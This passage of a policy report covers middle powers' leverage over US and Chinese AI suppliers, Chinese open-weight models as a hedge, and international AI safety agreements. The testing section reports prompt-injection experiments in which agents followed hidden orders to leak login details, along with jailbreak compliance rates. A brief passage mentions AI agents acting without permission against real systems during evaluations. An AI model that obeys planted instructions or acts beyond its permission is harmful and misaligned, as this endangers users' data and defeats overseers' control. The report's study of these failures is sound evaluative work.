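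Washington could break up such a coalition without attacking it openly. Brookings expects it might attach conditions to chip licences, tighten cloud contracts, threaten semiconductor tariffs or use its security ties to discourage members. The State Department's draft letter against belonging to both camps rules out "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with Pax Silica. Brookings notes that the draft does not name China, so it could also cover a coalition of American allies.

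The members would feel such pressure unequally. Canada depends on American buyers for most of its exports, Britain on American intelligence and AI labs, and Japan and South Korea on American troops. Brookings proposes stockpiling chips, using software that can move between clouds, and presenting the coalition as a complement to Pax Silica. Those steps would help in a short dispute, but in a long one the stockpiled chips would become outdated, and the country with the most to lose would be tempted to make its own deal, as the EU did over tariffs while Canada retaliated. Making access depend on contributions would discourage members from leaving, but only once the coalition owns something they would miss.

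The objection about money is partly about scale. If EU authorities committed 1% of their purchases, they would spend about €20 billion a year, twice the maximum public funding for the gigafactory tender. Suppliers would have to spend much of that on delivering the service, and even if they invested all of it, matching Stargate's $500 billion would take more than 20 years. Public purchasing could support a strong industry in railway or hospital AI but not a rival to OpenAI, and Brookings does not suggest that it could.

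The EU's €150 billion defence-loan programme, SAFE, has already tested whether middle powers will pay to buy together. Canada joined in December 2025 for a modest fee, days after Britain's talks collapsed because the British government thought the EU was asking far too much. Joint AI contracts will not be easy either, given that Britain and the EU could not agree on the price of buying weapons together during a war in Europe.

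Bargaining together would cost much less than building AI together, since it needs no new data centre. In June each government dealt with Washington separately over Fable and Mythos, and Britain asked for an exemption for itself. A joint request from Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU, backed by the Netherlands and South Korea, would have represented most of the labs' richest foreign markets and several of their essential suppliers. It might still have failed, but it is the step closest to what Carney recommended at Davos.

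## Chinese open-weight models as a hedge

A middle power can improve its bargaining position with Washington on its own by downloading a Chinese open-weight model. Nobody can withdraw the copy, and having it limits what an American supplier can demand, even if the country never uses it.

### What a download does not remove

A downloaded model still needs chips, which Washington can withhold. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in October 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 after compression (问舟 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). An Nvidia H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a ministry needs at least 18 just to hold the compressed model. American chip controls have little effect on much smaller models that fit on a good laptop.

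A downloaded copy also falls behind newer models. In the earlier illustration, the supplier could demand up to 70 once its model had improved to 150 and the open alternative to 80. If Chinese labs had stopped publishing, the alternative would have stayed at 70 and the supplier could have demanded up to 80.

The developer also decides how to train the model. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, notes that most models described as open come without their code or training data, so users have to trust the developer's account of what went into the model. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account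 unusually frank for a model launch. The decision was responsible, but it also gives a power company a weaker tool for finding its own security flaws. A less frank developer could have removed the same material without telling anyone.

### How many months behind

The value of the hedge depends on how far open models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. The gap is the number of days since a closed model first matched the best open model's current score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every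 day until someone publishes a better open model.

Epoch AI applies a more generous rule to its own Capabilities Index, treating an open model as caught up with a closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version of the index limited to hacking and defence. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks, including private ones whose questions developers cannot see.

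| Measure | Period | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 if the open model must score strictly higher |
| Epoch's cyber index (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | Undated | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | Undated | 8–10 months |

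Epoch suspects its four-month estimate of the gap is too low, because developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily to public tests than closed labs do. Closed labs also keep some of their best models internal, so no index includes those models.

Open models lag furthest behind closed ones in cyber capability, which is also where governments worry most. If that gap was about the same in June 2026, a security team that lost Mythos that month would have had to fall back on an open model with the hacking skills of late 2025. The gap matters much less for ordinary work. Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open models, reported in its autumn survey that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Zhipu (Z.ai), beat Claude Fable 5 in a web-design test. GLM-5.2's output costs $4.40 per million tokens and Fable 5's costs $50, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月*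 (2026).

### Who uses Chinese models

The most quoted evidence of adoption is downloads from Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models there. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) removes duplicate downloads and also covers other kinds of model. Its shares are 44% for China and 28% for the United States, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*.

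These figures classify models by the developer's country, so they do not show where the users are. Downloads are also a poor measure of use. A bank that downloads a model once and serves a million customers with it counts once, while an automated test that fetches a small model every night counts hundreds of times a year. Models with under a billion parameters make up 83% of all downloads of models whose size is known, and those above 100 billion only 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026). Most of these downloads are therefore of models far too small to replace Claude or ChatGPT.

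Adapting someone else's model into a derivative shows more commitment than downloading it. Lambert and Brand found that China's share of the base models for new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. One of the few national figures comes from a South Korean study of 1,845 models that accounts based in the country published between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3% started from a Chinese model, 35.9% from an American one and 14.9% from a Korean one. The Chinese share had been 1.2% in 2023, as Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, an article in China's state-run Global Times that relies on Korean newspapers. The study counts a student's experiment the same as a company's product and leaves out models that companies keep private. Meanwhile, the government removed Naver from its national contest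 for using a Chinese component.

Ordinary users, by contrast, mostly visit American chatbots. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) estimated that American services had about 93% of visits to chatbot websites across 135 countries in August 2025, although Chinese ones passed 10% in 30 countries, mostly developing countries or those close to Beijing. Microsoft, which sells a rival product, put DeepSeek's share in early 2026 at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Such estimates miss Chinese models that run inside other companies' products, as do counts of app downloads. *The Other AI Race* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) reports that DeepSeek was for a time the most downloaded app in 140 markets, but this reflects the popularity of its free chatbot rather than use of its weights.

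On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion tokens in the week to 9 August 2026 and American models 9.17 trillion, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026). However, most companies that use American models buy directly from the labs or the big clouds. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* reports that one hosting company, Fireworks, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is about as many as the Chinese and American models together processed on OpenRouter in that week.

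Scientific papers offer the clearest comparison between users with and without ties to China. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million papers for those that used a language model, then analyzed the ones that used a single model family. After adjusting for date and field, he estimated that 37.1% of those with an author at a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model in 2026. For papers with no visible link to China, the figure was 9.2%, up from 0.3% in 2023. Both groups used other open models at similar rates, so he concludes that researchers are choosing particular products rather than openness itself. Published papers lag current practice by months and are weak evidence of what companies or ministries use.

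The evidence suggests that developers in allied countries now commonly build on Chinese models, while the public there still mostly uses American chatbots.

### Singapore's change of base model

Singapore has gone further than most American partners by building a state project on a Chinese model. AI Singapore, the national AI programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It started the project in 2023 because Western models had been trained on little text in languages such as Thai, Malay and Burmese. It trained the first versions from scratch, then switched to adapting open models from Meta and Google. In late November 2025 it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

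AI Singapore and Alibaba gave mainly technical reasons for building on Qwen3. Alibaba had trained it on 119 languages and dialects, which made it a better starting point than a model trained mostly on English. AI Singapore then added more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. The new version also splits text into tokens in a way that better suits non-Latin scripts. Once compressed, it runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, which matters to small companies in Indonesia or Vietnam that cannot rent data centres. It ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own test of Southeast Asian languages.

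Less than three weeks later, on 12 December, Singapore became a founding signatory of Pax Silica. The two decisions can be reconciled. Singapore needs American chips for its data centres and has to reassure Washington that they will not leak to China. In February 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. Joining Pax Silica helps Singapore reassure Washington. Using a Chinese language model already stored on Singaporean computers does not increase the risk of chips leaking, and the declaration does not forbid signatories to use one.

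Singapore has also avoided depending on Alibaba alone. AI Singapore had released a version of the same generation based on Google's Gemma three months earlier, and it kept that version available. The bank OCBC also used models from several developers in 2025, when it ran about 30 internal tools on open models, using Gemma to summarise documents, Qwen to help write code and DeepSeek to analyse market trends. If one developer stopped releasing open models, Singapore would have to retrain on another base, which would be inconvenient but manageable.

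The Qwen version could still cause Singapore political trouble. Within days of its release, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had concluded that Alibaba belonged on a list of companies that help China's military, which Alibaba denied. The State Department's October warning to Pax Silica members does not mention models. If Washington extended the warning to models, Singapore could return to Gemma with a modest loss of quality, so AI Singapore's practice of keeping several base models also protects it against American pressure.

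### Banning an app and banning a file

Other American partners restricted DeepSeek in 2025, but mostly its app and website. Questions typed into the app go to a company subject to Chinese law, including a 2017 law that requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had passed users' questions, without their consent, to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Running the model's open weights on domestic servers avoids sending questions to DeepSeek.

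| Government | Date | What it restricted | Does it cover weights run locally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data-protection authority | January 2025 | DeepSeek's service, for all users | No |
| Australia | February 2025 | DeepSeek products and services on federal government devices | Unclear |
| South Korea's privacy regulator | February–April 2025 | New downloads of the app | No |
| Berlin's data-protection commissioner | June 2025 | Asked Apple and Google to remove the app | No |
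| Czech Republic | July 2025 | DeepSeek products in state administration | No, if the system has no contact with DeepSeek's servers |
| United States (Pentagon) | December 2025 | AI developed by DeepSeek | Yes |

The Czech rule is the most carefully written. It lets officials use DeepSeek's open models on isolated systems, provided the code is available for review. The American defence law of December 2025 targets any AI that DeepSeek developed, wherever it runs. That makes sense if the concern is what the model learned in training, but it bans more than necessary if the concern is data security.

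Running a model locally can also be unsafe. For example, the loading instructions on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face allow custom code supplied with the weights to run on the user's computer. A security team can read that code before using it, but it has to test how the model behaves because it cannot read 2.8 trillion parameters in the same way.

### What testers found

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the most detailed government test in autumn 2025. It ran three DeepSeek models itself and compared them with American ones. In one experiment, the models acted as agents for a user, and testers hid hostile instructions, such as an order to send the user's login details to a stranger, in material the agents read. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions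 as agents running on leading American models. When testers used a common technique to get round safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American comparison models.

CAISI belongs to the department that promotes American AI exports, and Chinese labs have since replaced the models it tested several times. The hijacking result should still worry a foreign ministry most, because an agent that reads emails from outsiders can leak secrets even when it runs on the ministry's own server. The failure to refuse malicious requests is a weaker argument against Chinese models in particular. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on several models. DeepSeek's R1 blocked none of them, but Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B also failed to block 96%, and OpenAI's closed o1-preview failed to block 26%.

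The American security company CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive words affect the code that DeepSeek-R1 writes. Using the model's raw weights, it ran 50 programming tasks, each with 121 variations in wording, and repeated every prompt five times. Without politically sensitive words, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of attempts, sometimes after planning the full program in its reasoning. CrowdStrike thought the security flaws could be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, and did not claim that DeepSeek had planted them.

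Censorship is easier to measure. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama refused under 3%. CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. Such censorship hardly matters to a factory but matters a great deal to a school or broadcaster in Taiwan.

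Users can train some of the censorship out of Chinese models. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained on 40,000 prompts to answer questions about some 300 topics censored in China. The retraining cost money and fixed only the topics Perplexity thought to include. Most buyers do not seem to care much about the censorship, as ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* argues.

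### How China's supply could narrow

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The American order of June, by contrast, cut off people who used a model over the internet.

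The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The exemption protects models that foreigners already have, which Beijing could not take back. The next generation of models could still need permission, even if the ministry grants it quickly. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

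A commissioned model like the one MiniMax made for Humain might be more exposed than a public release, because the developer transfers it privately to one foreign customer. A government that wants help from a Chinese lab would be wise to ask for the weights at the start of the contract rather than at the end.

Chinese companies can reduce the supply of open-weight models without a government order. In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it says rivals the leading American models, and kept the weights private, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Epoch's data already list Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through Alibaba's interface. The change is clearer in the tier below, where the same data list Qwen 3.5 Plus as a hosted version of an open model with 397 billion parameters and its successor, Qwen 3.6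 Plus, as closed.

Alibaba still publishes smaller models, and its Qwen3.8-27B became one of the most popular ever on Hugging Face in August 2026. A project like SEA-LION, which needs a model of about that size, has lost nothing so far. Countries that want an open model near the frontier now depend on a few other Chinese labs, such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and on those companies finding a way to fund open releases. Moonshot sold K3.1 Pro through its own interface for 12 days before publishing the weights, at half the price Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) predicts that the long-term future of open models will depend more on economics than on ability.

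Even China might also have to cut back on open releases if misuse became harmful enough, as Leicht (2025) argued in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* In October 2026 Epoch researchers showed that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each (listed in Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). ABC News reported that American officials accuse Chinese labs of large-scale distillation from American models, which Beijing denies. If the accusation is right and American labs find a way to stop the distillation, Chinese open models could fall further behind.

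### American and European substitutes

A country that distrusts Chinese models can download others. The best American open-weight model in December 2026 is Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka puts 177 days behind the frontier, compared with 93 days for China's K3.1 Pro. Avoiding Chinese models therefore means being about three months further behind on that index, which a defence ministry may well accept but a start-up probably won't.

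Once downloaded, an American open-weight model is just as permanent as a Chinese one. Washington could try to stop the next one from being published, though its recent policy has leaned towards allowing publication. Biden's diffusion rule controlled the weights of the strongest closed models but exempted published ones, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to release open models. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, want American firms to use permissive licences to counter the influence China hopes to gain. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, complains that American labs work in silos. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, reports that after American models broke into Hugging Face's systems, a Chinese model helped to investigate.

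华尔街见闻, citing an earlier Hugging Face survey, reports that most of the open models with more than 100 billion parameters that American organisations published in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones. The exceptions it names are Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series, Inkling from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large. A government that bans Chinese weights would have to check each model's origin as well as its publisher, as South Korea discovered with Naver.

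Europe offers fewer choices. The share of new derivatives built on European models fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026, by Lambert and Brand's count, and Dunivin found that only 0.8% of the 2026 papers relying on a single model family used Mistral. Switzerland's public universities have released Apertus with its training data and code as well as its weights, so a ministry can check what went into it. But its largest version has 70 billion parameters and is far from the frontier. AI Singapore has used the small version as another base for SEA-LION.

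The American substitute has become much more useful within the past week. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026, and the model's Progress Index score matches the one Claude Fable 5 had at its release in June. An ally that lost access to Fable 5 under the American order can now download an American model that scores as well and that no later order can take away.

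## Middle powers and international agreements on AI safety

Published weights let a country keep using a model if a foreign supplier cuts off access, but no safety agreement could recall the copies if the model turned out to be dangerous. More generally, a middle power that wants both several AI suppliers and strict safety rules has conflicting goals. The US and China would already need a treaty to limit their labs, and every additional AI power would have to join it, because a country that stayed out could build what the others had given up.

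*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, it estimates that someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. A successful European or Korean frontier lab would make that happen sooner. Middle powers have mostly asked for both outside checks on the strongest models and wider access to AI in the same documents, without addressing the trade-off between them.

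### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held four global AI summits since 2023, and safety lost ground at each of the last two.

| Summit | Who signed the main statement | Who stayed out | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No leading AI power | Catastrophic risk from frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
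| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | US and UK | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, including the US and China | No leading AI power | Access, skills and growth |

At Bletchley, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In Seoul, the firmest promises came from companies. Sixteen of them, including China's Zhipu, agreed to define which risks they would consider intolerable and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below that level.

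The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit declaration for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", while the British government said the text did too little to address national security and global governance.

The signatories of the New Delhi declaration want affordable connectivity and wider access to the resources needed for AI, and they take note of a voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The declaration also covers science, worker training and energy-efficient systems. In the passage on secure and trusted AI, the signatories endorse "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions, along with a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks. The declaration sets no limits on models and does not require anyone to test them or report accidents.

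Washington could sign because the text placed no demands on American labs. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said at the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." American pressure was only part of the reason the summits shifted away from safety. France and India wanted their summits to attract investment, and many developing countries care more about getting computing power than about the risks of models they can't afford to train.

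### The September call for control

Safety returned to the agenda after a series of accidents. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents acting without permission against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues.

On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026) with other governments. It carries the names of leaders or ministers from 20 countries and of von der Leyen for the European Commission. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments would share reports of serious incidents and help every region get trusted evaluations. UN members would also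 explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

At least seven of the 20 countries, including Germany, Singapore and the UAE, also belong to Pax Silica, the American supply-chain partnership, yet they are asking for controls that American officials reject. A day later the Dutch government's copy listed 21 countries, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the US, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency.

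### What the Paris Call promises

Macron brought companies into the talks on 9 November 2026, when about 50 people met at the Élysée Palace or joined by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as six states (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia). Four civil-society groups, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, also backed the text.

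The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the list but leaves out Sakana AI, for a total of nine states and nine companies. The wording also changed slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) names verification among the urgent tasks, along with transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Canadian copy does not.

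Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing practices. A company that already lets the British institute test its models could probably keep the testing promise without changing anything. The September call would have made testing compulsory. The wording may be softer because the companies were involved.

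Developers make a firmer commitment to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Covering internal use matters because a lab may keep its strongest model for its own staff, where customers and most regulators can't see it. The commitment covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes weights that others have downloaded. The signatories acknowledge the risk that users will remove safeguards from open models, but they want to preserve the benefits of publishing weights.

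On incident alerts, the signatories commit to sharing information and giving early warning, but the specific provisions are weaker. They "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of promptly sharing news of serious cyber and AI-control failures, and they will explore whether a new mechanism for this would help. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all parties agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format.

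The Paris Call has no deadlines, penalties or common limit on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call lacks enforcement power. Signatories commit to follow safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this requires little of them in countries without such standards.

Neither the United States nor China signed, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Google and Meta also stayed out. Three of the most important American AI companies made promises at the meeting, but they still have to obey Washington, as the June order against Anthropic showed. If their promise to share information about a dangerous model conflicted with an American order to keep it secret, they would have to follow the order.

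### The UN's year and the testing network

Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further and urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. He also wanted governments to learn from one another's accidents and near misses.

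The next day he told the UN Security Council that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft and medicines. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also reports that he wanted to use two existing UN bodies to reach agreement. The 40-expert Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives all countries the same evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets every government take part in the discussion. Neither body can compel a company to hand over a model or stop a release. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

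A country with little experience of frontier AI, such as Barbados, gains more from these bodies than Britain does, because Britain has its own testers. Participants at the Barbados summit also proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies pay for shared regional pools of AI chips, so that every country has a basic level of computing power. The Paris Call does not include this proposal.

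The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) contrasts Guterres's appeal with the September White House agreement, which rests mainly on self-regulation. A move from self-regulation to independent oversight within a year looks unlikely. Britain may offer a second route, since Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that London wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the US and China, but it works by consensus.

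Technical cooperation has lasted longer than most of the political declarations. In 2024 nine governments and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes, with members including the US, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya. Members run joint tests and compare methods so that Canada, for example, can use results from Singapore. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member. The signatories of the Paris Call want the network to make evaluations more comparable, but its members can test only the models that companies give them access to.

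### A bloc that demands limits

Some writers want middle powers to pressure the superpowers rather than persuade them. In 2025 Alex Amadori and colleagues, who work on AI safety in Britain, proposed a coalition that would renounce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and use trade restrictions to push the superpowers to do the same. The coalition could shut AI companies out of its markets or withhold the machines, memory and materials they need.

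Access to a country's market gives it the most influence over AI companies when its rules require changes to the model itself. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether European rules work this way. One side argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller safety documents only for Europe, which costs little and leaves other countries with the weaker documents. The other replies that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires safety measures inside the model, so a company that follows it will probably do so worldwide rather than maintain two models.

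A lab could not satisfy a cap on capability by filing documents, so it would have to obey the cap or leave the market. In the earlier illustration, a bloc that excluded an American model worth 100 and used an open one worth 70 would lose 30. Cheap open models shrink that loss, which makes the bloc's threat to exclude American models more credible. But the best open models are Chinese, so pressure on American labs alone would send customers to Chinese rivals, and Washington would have a good reason to reject the demand. The bloc would have to restrict both countries' frontier models at once, and its members would lose some of their best fallbacks.

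Withholding supplies, as in a South Korean memory embargo, would hurt the suppliers too. A coalition could share those losses, but the Netherlands and South Korea would bear far more of them than Canada, so members would need to agree on compensation before the dispute began.

### Brokers between rivals

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) proposes a less confrontational role for middle powers. Even the developers of large models can't fully explain what they do, and neither Washington nor Beijing can credibly check what the other claims about its AI. Medicines regulators faced a similar problem with drugs whose exact workings were unknown, and relied on trials, disclosure and monitoring after sale. Tran thinks middle powers with technical skill and ties to both sides could run such procedures for AI. The paper studies South Korea, Singapore and India.

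Suppose China and the US both promised not to release models that could help a novice build a biological weapon. Singaporean testers could run the same agreed tests on an American and a Chinese model in a secure facility and tell both governments only whether each model had passed. Neither side would have to show its rival the weights or the dangerous answers.

Tran expects these countries to delay commitments, align with a great power only on some matters, and translate between different systems of rules. The first two habits could undermine the third, because both sides must trust a certifier not to skew results, and a government known for strategic ambiguity may struggle to earn that trust. Beijing could also object to Singapore as a certifier because it belongs to Pax Silica, to India because of its border dispute with China, and to South Korea because it depends on American troops.

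The offer has a precedent. In the mid-1980s the leaders of India, Sweden, Mexico, Argentina, Greece and Tanzania offered to help monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests. Moscow welcomed the idea, but Washington declined it. The failure of that offer shows that willing and competent brokers are not enough when one rival does not want the agreement.

### An American and Chinese halt that others join

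Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, have drafted an agreement led by the US and China, which would form its executive council. The agreement would stop progress toward superintelligence until developers could make it safe, but people could keep using existing AI. Almost every other country would join, attracted by security and access to AI infrastructure or pushed by sanctions.

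The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Members would track new chips through the concentrated supply chain and find existing ones through intelligence work, power use data and inspections. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research on better algorithms, because these let developers get more capability from the same computing power.

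The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk, and it would stop most of the national projects that middle powers are funding. South Korea, for example, plans to buy a cluster of 10,000 chips. If each chip delivered about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, the cluster would reach the limit in about 28 hours. The new Korean chips are faster than that.

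Under the plan, middle powers would give up ambitions, while the superpowers would give up a lead they already have, and nobody would need to catch up. But the council would start with two members and admit other states only if they had significant power or specific leverage over AI development. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would have good claims to a seat because the plan depends on tracking chips, but Kenya would not. An order in which two governments decide how much computing anyone may use is close to what Carney and Modi say they oppose, even if its purpose is safety.

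Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist, and that the halt would end the US lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They argue for accepting these drawbacks because they consider the risk of human extinction much larger. A government that thinks extinction very unlikely has little reason to accept the terms.

### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

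The usual objection to a halt is that each superpower would do better by cheating. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this objection with a model in which losing control of AI can be worse than losing to a rival. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe causes each state damage *C*. A state that races and wins avoids catastrophe with probability *s*, set at 0.85, while one that pauses takes no such risk. Racing improves the odds of winning by an amount that depends on *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*, where *σ* is uncertainty about the technology. *L* is a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice.

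- If the rival pauses, a state pauses when *C* ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *L* − 1.
- If the rival races, it pauses when *C* ≥ *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *L* − 1.

For two equally capable states, *L* is one half, and the formulas give these values:

| Conditions | *C* needed to pause if the rival pauses | *C* needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1), *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
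| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7), *σ* = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, two states will race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, each will pause whatever the other does. Between those values, each wants to pause only if the other will, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to pause.

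If one state has an 88% chance of winning and the other values stay as in the first row, that state will pause alone once *C* passes about 1.4, but the follower will keep racing until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader's pause gives a reckless follower a chance to catch up.

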